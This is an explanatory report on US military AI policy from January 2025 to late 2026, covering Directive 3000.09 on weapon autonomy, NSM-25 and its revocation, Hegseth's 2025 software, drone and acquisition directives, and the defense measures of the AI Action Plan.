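# US defense AI policy under the second Trump administration

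## Military AI rules in January 2025 and what was revoked

US defense AI policy is the body of laws, presidential orders, departmental rules and contract terms that govern how the American military buys, tests and uses artificial intelligence. It changed quickly after Donald Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025. By December 2026 the administration had replaced President Joe Biden's main policy on national security AI, pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and reorganized the offices that buy and test it. It had also broken with Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, over whether a company may limit how the military uses its models.

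The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has also used the secondary name Department of War since an executive order of September 5, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress.

The Pentagon already used AI widely when Trump took office in January 2025. In 2017 it started Project Maven, a program to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage, and it has since used Maven's tools to find targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Other systems forecast when equipment will need repair. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, cites a reported figure of more than 800 unclassified AI projects as of 2023. Most of the rules below concern uses closer to targeting, where an error can kill civilians, than to repair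 forecasting, where an error wastes money.

### Kinds of rule

Six kinds of rule bear on military AI, and they differ mainly in who can undo them.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress passes another law, or a court strikes it down | A duty to tell Congress within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons |
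| Executive order | The president | Any later president signs a new order | Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI |
| National security memorandum | The president, sometimes with a secret annex | Any later president signs a new memorandum | NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on national security AI |
| Pentagon directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Either official reissues or cancels it | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons |
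| Secretary's memo | The Secretary of Defense | The same or a later Secretary writes another | The AI ethical principles of 2020 |
| Contract clause | The Pentagon and a supplier | The two agree on new wording, or the contract ends | A developer's limits on military use of its model |

In January 2025, nearly all the limits specific to military AI came from presidents and Secretaries of Defense, so a president or Secretary could remove them without a vote in Congress. Congress had imposed some reporting duties, including the 30-day notice in the table, which comes from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The Constitution and the law of war also bind the military whatever tools it uses, and no executive order can change that.

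Presidential orders usually end with a clause denying outsiders any right to sue over them, and both of Trump's January 2025 orders dealing with AI include one. If an agency ignores such an order, it is up to the agency's superiors in the executive branch to enforce it.

### The 2020 principles and the offices that applied them

The oldest of these rules on AI ethics dates from Trump's first term. On February 21, 2020 Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) repeats them in full:

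- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for what AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its makers built it, with methods and data that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
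- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

The Pentagon calls the wider program of principles, reviews and tools "Responsible AI". As Toh and Ayoub point out, the principles have no legal force of their own. But officials can write them into directives and contracts, and in 2023 they added them to Directive 3000.09, which requires AI in weapons with autonomous functions to be consistent with the five principles. If a Secretary withdrew only the 2020 memo, its wording would therefore remain in the directive.

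Three offices did much of the practical work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, issued guidance on testing AI and on turning the principles into requirements that engineers could check. The Defense Innovation Unit connected the military with technology companies and quickly awarded contracts for prototypes. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created, approved test plans for major weapons and independently judged whether the weapons worked in realistic conditions.

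The principles proved hard to apply. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit turned them into guidelines with worksheets, on which suppliers had to explain, for example, how they would prevent manipulation of a model. Its own review a year later found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic facts about how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and relied on suppliers to monitor themselves. This safeguard was therefore already weak before the second Trump administration, and any comparison of before and after has to start from how officials actually applied the principles.

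### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is stricter in form. It dates from 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the current revision on January 25, 2023. The policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and call off the attack. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

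Under the directive, whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether an operator has selected a specific target or target group. If an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and a missile then homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a weapon to find and destroy any tank of a given model, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific target group.

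The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service has corrected a number of news reports that said it did. It mainly requires designers to build both kinds of system so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment here does not mean manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon, and takes care to do so lawfully, may satisfy the requirement even if the weapon then chooses its own target.

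The directive gets its force from a special review by senior officials, in addition to the legal review and testing already required for the weapons covered. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve it again before it enters operational use. At the first stage, officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended or else stop and request human input, and that the testing plans are credible. At the second stage, they need evidence that the weapon works as intended: results from realistic tests, trained operators, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

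Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against incoming attack, provided they target objects and not people. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as devices that disable electronics, are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The policy does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

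It is unclear how much the review filtered out. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever required it, and in 2023 declined to say whether that was still true. The military may have built no weapons that fell outside the exemptions, or the prospect of review may have discouraged people from proposing them; the public record does not show which.

The 2023 revision drew criticism. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that a system was robust enough to minimize failures, while the 2023 version requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence". The revision also changed the definition of an unintended engagement from force that results in damage to unintended people or objects to force used against them. Toh and Ayoub report that some human rights experts fear the military could now overlook harm to civilians near an intended target. The fear has some basis in the wording,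 though the 2023 definition still covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war permits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon news report, quotes an unnamed official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The revision was made under Biden, so the text Trump inherited was already somewhat looser than the original.

### NSM-25 and its framework

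Biden's policy for AI outside weapons was newer and much longer. Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, the general AI order Biden signed in October 2023, called for a separate memorandum on national security. That memorandum was NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated October 24, 2024. It was nearly 40 pages long, and *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged it by far the fullest statement of American policy on AI and national security up to then.

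Much of NSM-25 was meant to speed up AI development and adoption rather than restrict them. Biden told agencies to attract foreign AI experts, build large computing facilities and protect American AI companies from espionage. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group to recommend ways to buy AI faster and make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete.

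The restrictions came mostly in a companion document of the same date, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI in "national security systems", a term from federal law for computer systems used in intelligence, military command, weapons and other direct military missions. Routine payroll or personnel software does not count. Under the framework agencies could not use AI to:

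- profile or track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for "a lawful and justified reason";
- estimate likely casualties before a strike, unless the system had gone through rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw the estimate;
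- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- take humans out of the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans had conditions or exceptions. The item on casualty estimates in effect allowed them under certain conditions, and Toh and Ayoub argue that the exception for emotional states was loose enough to allow the practice in combat.

A second tier covered "high-impact" uses, meaning those where an AI output serves as a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. Examples were identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when that could affect the person's liberty. For each such use an agency had to:

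1. write an assessment of the purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible failures, and drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks that remained;
2. test it in realistic conditions, where practicable with a reviewer who had no part in building it;
3. look for unlawful discrimination and guard against staff trusting the machine too readily;
4. train the operators, name the people accountable for decisions, and give staff a way to report misuse;
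5. keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

Agencies also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the listed practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Toh and Ayoub consider this a loophole. They also object that Congress had no right to see the inventories. The objection to waivers is more serious, because an agency could exempt the uses that most needed testing. But the officer had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the national security adviser within three days, so someone outside the agency would know.

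AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09, which awkwardly split targeting between two sets of rules. In Toh and Ayoub's reading, the framework seemingly governed a system that only identified targets, while the directive applied if the same system also struck them.

The most demanding part of the framework was not yet due when Trump took office. Agencies had 60 days to appoint chief AI officers and governance boards, a deadline that passed in December 2024 while Biden was still president. They had 180 days to begin following the practices for high-impact uses, which gave them until April 22, 2025, three months into Trump's term.

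### The orders of January 20 and 23

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 Biden orders and memoranda on subjects from climate to immigration. It gives no reason specific to AI. NSM-25 is not on the list, but the same order directed the national security adviser to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which Trump should rescind.

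Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. Section 5 directed the presidential advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked Executive Order 14110 and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate". If they couldn't do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memos on AI in civilian government.

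### What this left standing

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 had a limited effect on military AI rules. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that revoking the order did not itself cancel what officials had already done under it. This applies even more strongly to NSM-25, which is a separate presidential instrument. On April 2, 2025, WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach*, a law firm's guide for businesses, listed NSM-25 among the Biden measures still in effect, about four weeks after the 45-day period for recommending rescissions had ended.

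The ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 were at even less risk of being revoked. Both predate Executive Order 14110, so the review that Trump ordered on January 23 of actions taken under that order did not cover them. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 text of the directive as current.

Some of the documents that NSM-25 and its framework relied on were revoked. NSM-25 took its basic definitions from section 3 of Executive Order 14110, which was no longer in force. The framework defined some high-impact uses by referring to an appendix of M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget's 2024 memo on AI in civilian agencies. OMB rescinded that memo in April 2025 and replaced it with M-25-21. Officials could still apply the framework by using the definitions in the old documents, but those who preferred not to could argue that those documents were no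 longer in force.

The budget office's 2025 memos on civilian AI use, like their Biden-era predecessors, exempt AI in national security systems. Biden had covered those systems in NSM-25, whereas the 2025 memos leave them to Pentagon guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). A Pentagon payroll program therefore came under the new civilian rules, while a program that sorted intelligence for a strike formally remained under Biden's rules. This lasted until June 5, 2026, when Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

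There is very little evidence on whether anyone in the Pentagon followed NSM-25 during those sixteen months. The framework made compliance hard for outsiders to check. Inventories went to the White House, and agencies could withhold much of their annual oversight reports from the public. The Secretary of Defense had to publish a yearly count of waivers, but that count would not show which safeguards officials had waived or whether they followed the rest. In March 2026, Toh and Ayoub found no independent mechanism for verifying compliance and reported that the administration was still considering how to update the memorandum.

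The White House later complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", as quoted in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Unless the complaint was only rhetoric, it suggests that some agencies were following NSM-25, but the memorandum that replaced it gives no example of a project that NSM-25 delayed. There is also indirect evidence that the 2020 principles may not have been followed. The Defense Innovation Unit removed its Responsible AI guidelines from its website at some point in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not establish whether its staff still used them.

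## The 2025 directives on software, drones and buying

While Biden's memorandum on national security AI stayed formally in force, Pete Hegseth, Trump's Secretary of Defense, changed how the Pentagon buys things. In 2025 he issued directives on software in March, on small drones in July, and on the whole buying system in November. These directives affect AI, though none is mainly about it, because the military gets its AI as software or inside equipment such as drones, and the buying rules determine who tests a product and who can reject it.

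### Why the Pentagon wanted speed

Much of the case for faster buying comes from the Pentagon's own record, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of the executive branch, has documented for decades. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the costliest weapon programs had consistently run late and over budget since 1990. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that major programs took more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, up from the year before. Any AI that officials specified at the start of such a program would be obsolete long before a soldier used it.

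The war in Ukraine made the delay look dangerous. In his July memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties there. He also wrote that America's adversaries together produced millions of cheap drones a year, while US units lacked the small lethal drones they needed. He did not name China, but he gave priority to units in the Indo-Pacific. In November 2025, the Pentagon's acquisition office complained in the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* that the number of prime contractors had shrunk from 51 after the Cold War to five.

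These are good reasons to buy faster, but they don't show which checks to drop. GAO attributes the delays partly to overly prescriptive requirements, which a Secretary can cut. It also attributes them partly to technology that was not ready when programs began, and removing a review would not fix that.

### The March software memo

In 2020, the Pentagon set up the Software Acquisition Pathway, a buying procedure designed for software. Its rules required government and contractor teams to release and improve software in short cycles (DefenseScoop, 2025). Hegseth's March 6 directive, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (Department of Defense, 2025), made this pathway the preferred one for all software development, in both weapons and business systems. He complained that the Pentagon still bought software through a process built around hardware.

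He also made two flexible contracting methods the default for programs on the pathway. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, officials describe a problem and companies propose products or services to solve it. An Other Transaction is an agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts. Congress had authorized both methods years earlier, and the legal conditions for using them still applied, but officials no longer had to justify choosing them over an ordinary contract. The default covered programs still in the planning phase.

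The main beneficiaries were program offices and their contracting staff. Hegseth barred the services and defense agencies from restricting these contracting methods beyond what statute required. The ban applied only to contracting methods, and the memo removed no test or security review. But the safeguards in a purchase could still change, because the parties to an Other Transaction negotiate many terms that the regulation would otherwise supply, so protection depends more on what officials think to ask for.

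The under secretary for acquisition had 30 days, until April 5, 2025, to submit a plan for carrying out the memo. In November the acquisition office listed the memo among reforms already in effect but did not mention the plan. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer wrote the memo's defaults into a standing instruction.

The memo's effect on practice is less clear. GAO reported in July 2026 that weapon programs had increased their use of modern software methods outside the pathway, which Hegseth had told program managers to prefer. The memo therefore can't explain all of the increase.

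### The September 2026 rules on AI-written code

That standing instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), also contains the Pentagon's requirements for using AI to write software. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, approved it on August 31, and it took effect on September 8. Davies encourages staff to use AI for programming, under these conditions:

- Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies, and must treat it as "unverified input".
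- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write.
- Staff may not put nonpublic Pentagon code or documents into a generative AI service unless it runs on Pentagon systems and has approval.
- Suppliers of AI tools for proprietary Pentagon software must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models, and must allow auditing.
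- Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

Harper (2026) observed in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the restrictions on data reflect a worry that staff will leak sensitive information through commercial AI tools.

The instruction also covers software that contains AI. Before deploying an AI capability, the responsible organization must assess the risks of that particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks and verify that the system meets them. After deployment, it must keep monitoring performance and look for unintended bias. These new requirements, which Hegseth's Pentagon wrote while also removing old ones, overlap with the "traceable", "reliable" and "equitable" principles of 2020 but are more concrete.

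The instruction has gaps. It requires an explicit review of code that is not critical to security or safety, but does not clearly require a person to do the review, so an automated tool might suffice. It also excludes software that the Pentagon pays for from its research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use, so a team could build an AI prototype for years before the instruction applied. Organizations can also request exceptions.

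To speed up testing, the instruction requires operational testers to accept automated test results and data from live use if these are realistic enough. Projects must still undergo periodic cybersecurity tests by independent government teams. As of December 2026, the instruction is only three months old, so it is too early to judge how well staff follow it.

### A small drone before and after July 2025

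The drone memo removed more checks than the software memo. Congress restricts military purchases of drones and critical components from China and certain other countries. In 2021 and 2022, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on applying those restrictions. Hegseth rescinded that guidance. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*, the Pentagon created a process called Blue UAS in 2020 to certify commercial drones for military use. Hegseth kept the list of certified drones, now called the Blue List, and added more ways for drones to get onto it.

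Hegseth's new rules cover drones of up to 55 pounds. He argued that these drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and told the services to account for them as consumable goods instead of durable property. A drone lost in training therefore counts as a used supply, like spent ammunition.

Suppose an Army brigade commanded by a colonel wants a ten-pound quadcopter with software that recognizes vehicles on video and follows one the operator picks. The table lists the main checks.

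| Step | Before July 10, 2025 | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the drone | The 2021 and 2022 policies govern the purchase and any exception | The colonel may buy a commercial drone or a prototype, or have soldiers build one, if it complies with statute |
| Chinese parts | Statute restricts them | The restrictions remain, but the colonel may buy the minimum needed for purposes such as research, testing and training |
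| Authority to operate | Officials above the unit decide | The colonel decides and cannot delegate the decision; the drone must stay off Pentagon networks |
| Airworthiness | The service's requirements apply | The service exempts small drones, with few exceptions |
| Operator training | Joint minimum standards apply | The service sets its own standards to suit the mission |
| Adding a weapon | A weapons board reviews the request | The board still reviews it, but must respond within 30 days |
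| Letting software choose targets | Directive 3000.09 applies | Directive 3000.09 still applies; the colonel may test autonomous drones only if they are non-lethal |

The last row depends on what the brigade wants the software to do. If the brigade arms the quadcopter and an operator selects the individual vehicle to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. Such a weapon did not need the special review by senior officials before the memo and does not need it now. If the brigade wants the drone to find and attack any vehicle of a given type, the weapon is autonomous and needs the review unless officials waive it. Hegseth did not mention the directive in the memo or exempt small drones from it.

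For an unarmed drone, the larger change is who judges whether the AI works. The colonel can now approve the drone for use without outside review, and a brigade may have nobody qualified to evaluate a vision model. Dropping the airworthiness rules and training standards has little effect on whether software can tell a tank from a tractor, because they mostly concern safe flight. The requirement to keep the drone off Pentagon networks limits the damage from compromised software but does not prevent misidentification.

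Hegseth also asked for daily data collection to support "nightly model retraining", and for software updates within hours. Each update needs an automated cybersecurity check and a quick authorization from command. Speed matters because drone technology goes out of date quickly in combat. But a retrained model can make mistakes that the tested version did not, and a cybersecurity check is not designed to find them. To find such mistakes, units would need to repeat their recognition tests after retraining, which the memo does not explicitly require.

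A bulk order of compliant American drones needs approval from the first general, admiral or equivalent civilian executive above the unit. After testing, that official may approve the order and certify the model for the Blue List, using a checklist from the Defense Innovation Unit. Any US military unit may then buy and operate that model. Foreign drones from permitted countries, and unfamiliar American ones with complicated supply chains, go to one of several certifying agencies, which must respond within 14 days.

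### Drone deadlines and deliveries

Hegseth set a dense schedule:

- by September 1, 2025, each of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force was to form experimental drone units;
- by October 8, 2025, the services were to designate at least three national ranges for drone training;
- by January 1, 2026, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees suppliers' performance, was to take over the Blue List;
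- by the end of 2026, every squad was to have cheap, expendable drones, with Indo-Pacific combat units first;
- by the end of 2027, the United States was to have "small UAS domain dominance", UAS being the military's abbreviation for drones and their control equipment.

Most of the evidence covers preparations rather than results. An undated notice on the Defense Innovation Unit's *Blue UAS* page describes the list as "transitioning" to the contract agency. This confirms that the transfer began, but not that it finished on time. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a June memo, put unmanned systems under a single manager.

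The largest figure for the effort, more than 300,000 drones, comes from the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. It is the number requested from manufacturers, not the number delivered. In early December 2026, the deadline for equipping every squad was still a few weeks away. Even full delivery would only partly show whether the effort had worked, because squads also need trained operators and places to practice, and Hegseth gave the services until 2027 to include drones in major training events.

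### The November overhaul

On November 7, 2025, Hegseth extended the same approach to nearly everything the Pentagon buys. In a speech at the National War College, he presented three memos, one each on the buying system, the process for setting military requirements, and arms transfers to allies. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists the memos together with the acquisition strategy, which Trump had required by executive order that April.

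Under the old system, the services first put a proposed capability through a joint requirements process. Before a major program formally began, it also needed an "analysis of alternatives", a long study comparing possible solutions. Several offices could then delay the program, and none was accountable for the result. *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing for the Aerospace Corporation, summarizes the Pentagon's diagnosis that no single leader could trade speed against cost and performance, and that officials had more incentive to satisfy every specification than to deliver on time.

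The overhaul abolishes the joint requirements process. *From DAS to WAS* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that the overhaul also replaces analyses of alternatives with competitive prototyping, in which companies demonstrate working versions for officials to compare. This could well be an improvement for AI, since a trial on realistic data usually reveals more about a model than a paper study does.

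The new portfolio acquisition executives gained the most authority. Each runs a group of related programs and is the single official accountable for its results. Program managers report directly to the executive, who reports directly to the service's head of acquisition. The executives may give up some performance to field a system sooner, and may move money between programs within set limits. They are to serve for at least four years, and their incentive pay depends on delivery times, competition and mission outcomes.

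Products that are wholly or partly commercial became the default. Officials may also accept a proposal that departs from the stated requirements if it solves the military problem. This helps AI companies that already have a product. It also means the Pentagon will more often buy AI designed for other customers, and will have to find out for itself how well it works in war.

The new structure creates a conflict of interest in testing. Under its acquisition strategy, the Pentagon gives portfolio executives direct authority over testing and engineering staff, and expects technical experts to help reduce the testing that weapons need for certification. An executive whose pay depends partly on fast delivery will therefore supervise people whose findings could delay it. The measures of success also favor speed. According to Hastings, the primary measures track how long it takes to get from a validated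 need to a usable capability, while the share of equipment ready for missions is a secondary measure.

The Pentagon says it has too many people managing tests and too few carrying them out. It promises more ranges, equipment and testers, and returns oversight of testing to the services for most programs. These changes followed cuts to the central test office earlier in 2025. More capacity would help, but it would not make testers independent of the executive. The law still provides for independent operational testing of programs the central office oversees, so the risk is greatest in programs that the office no longer oversees.

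### Results by late 2026

The reorganization began quickly. The Army named six portfolio executives within a week, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* reports that the service's first five were existing program executives who received new titles and more authority.

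The written rules have taken longer. According to Hastings, the acquisition office had 45 days to issue guidance and the services had 60 days to submit their plans. About two weeks after the speech, the law firm Venable wrote in its summary, *The Department of War's New Acquisition Strategy* (2025), that the effect on contractors was still hard to tell. Hegseth also ordered an update of the Pentagon's main series of acquisition instructions. Ten months later, Davies's software instruction still relied on the 2020 versions of the rules for the software pathway and for testing.

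Some specialists doubt that the overhaul is as new as Hegseth suggested. Schwartz (2026), in *Department of War Acquisition Reform*, points out that the Pentagon had already tried longer terms for program managers and portfolio management, and that buying commercial products was already policy. This history suggests that the difficulty is in carrying out such reforms, and GAO has found that the Pentagon struggled to execute earlier ones with the same aim.

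GAO's July 2026 assessment provides the best available evidence of what happens when the Pentagon tries to develop and field weapons faster. It covers 104 of the most expensive weapon programs, including 23 on the "middle tier" pathway, which Congress created in 2015 for rapid prototyping and fielding within about five years. The Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in those 23. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the pathway with immature technology. Of eight such programs still on the pathway, seven had technology that needed more development. Some programs reached the end of the pathway without producing anything the military could field.

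These figures are relevant to the theory behind the 2025 directives, because the middle tier already exempted programs from much of the usual process, and many still stalled because the technology did not work yet. AI is especially exposed to this problem, since a model can perform well in a demonstration and badly in unfamiliar conditions. The figures do not show that the directives failed, since most of the programs started earlier and very large weapon projects are a poor guide to a colonel's purchase of quadcopters.

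GAO recommended that the Pentagon require programs on rapid pathways to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO also found that most programs had trouble with staffing and were not replacing acquisition workers who left. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that these shortages were slowing even the rapid programs. Portfolio executives have gained wide authority over engineers, contracting officers and testers, but many of their programs are short-staffed.

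## Defense provisions of the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, thirteen days after Hegseth's drone memo, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan covers topics from power lines to biosecurity. Only about one of its 28 pages deals specifically with the Pentagon's use of AI, but recommendations that affect the military also appear under research, data centers, cybersecurity and foreign policy.

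### A list of recommendations

The plan has no legal force of its own, and the Workplace Privacy Report (2025), a law blog, noted that it introduced no new laws or mandates. Trump's advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security signed it and described its contents as policy recommendations. An agency can act on a recommendation only with the powers and money it already has, unless Trump signs an order or Congress passes a law. Trump acted on three of its subjects the day the plan was released, signing orders to speed up permits for data centers, promote exports of American AI, and keep ideological bias out of the AI that agencies buy.

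The measures for the Pentagon have no deadlines, and the White House did not assign them to an office. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) noted that the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, had no named role in any of them.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington think tank, is the fullest count of what agencies have done. It judged that by August 27, 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public information. "Completed" is a low bar, because an agency can often reach it by publishing guidance or opening a program. Some military work is also secret, so a gap in the public record does not prove that nothing happened.

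### Five measures for the Pentagon

The White House wanted the Pentagon to identify the AI skills its workforce needs and train people in them. GAO had already recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money to finish. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

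Use of AI has grown much faster than workforce planning. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial generative AI, reached 1.3 million users in five months, according to Converge Digest. This fits another recommendation in the plan, that federal employees who could benefit from the best language models should have access to them and training in their use. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, found that fewer than half of Pentagon staff were using AI in June 2026. The 1,775% figure depends heavily on how little staff used AI before, and neither figure measures how well they use it.

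The White House also proposed an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground". The Pentagon was first to determine what technology, locations, security and resources the facility would need. The name suggests simulation, which lets testers run a drone's software through thousands of encounters without risking people or aircraft. Units could also use it to retest drone software after retraining, which the drone memo does not explicitly require. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had scoped or opened the facility. The closest equivalent is a House Armed Services Committee proposal for regional test hubs and a central repository of test facilities, which would serve weapons and new technology generally rather than AI in particular.

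For routine work, the plan recommended a faster way to evaluate the Pentagon's workflows and a list of those to automate first. Once AI performed a workflow successfully, the Pentagon was to switch that workflow to AI permanently as soon as practicable. It is unclear whether officials drew up the list, but automation is going ahead. Converge Digest reported that GenAI.mil already had hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot that uses AI to manage classification and sensitive information. The memo behind the pilot blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

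Document classification shows why a permanent switch to automation needs care. A model can expose secrets by classifying documents too low, or keep information from people who need it by classifying them too high. The White House did not define successful automation or say what should happen if a model's performance later declined.

In a major war, the military would compete with ordinary customers for commercial data centers, so the White House recommended agreements that would give the Pentagon priority in a national emergency. DefenseScoop (2026) reported on May 1 that eight companies had agreed to supply AI on classified networks, including those for top secret data. Those agreements concern everyday supply, and no published agreement covers emergency priority, though the Pentagon might have reasons to keep one secret.

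The fifth measure concerns the Senior Military Colleges, a small group of colleges, including Texas A&M and The Citadel, that train cadets outside the service academies. The White House wanted them to become centers of AI research and to teach AI to students in every major. Congress passed a related measure in December 2025. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, section 224 of the fiscal 2026 defense act directs the Secretary to establish at least one institute for national security AI research. It is unclear how much the colleges have changed their courses.

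### Secure data centers

The White House expected agencies to run AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, and wanted data centers that could withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. It asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical standards for these centers, and asked agencies to use more classified computing.

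The standards are incomplete. The Wilson Center describes NIST's SP 800-239 as an initial draft that analyzes threats to AI data centers and offers basic recommendations. The agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal has opened its first cloud service for secret nuclear data but publishes no figures on its use. In June 2026, Trump used NSPM-11 to order a roadmap for high-security computing and to direct agencies to form security partnerships with companies. The partnerships follow another of the plan's recommendations, that the Pentagon and others help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

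The Pentagon has also asked Congress for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. An official cited the action plan in explaining the request, which is about 2 percent of the Pentagon's total. The Pentagon currently funds scattered clusters of chips. The new money would pay for hardened, government-owned data centers at several sites and a first fleet of AI supercomputers to fill them.

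At least some of the $29.5 billion depends on a separate budget bill, and few details have been published. The fiscal 2027 request also contains a $4.2 billion procurement line for AI infrastructure. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*, that line has no breakdown by program and no named agency to run it. The initiative will remain a plan until Congress provides the money and builders finish the sites.

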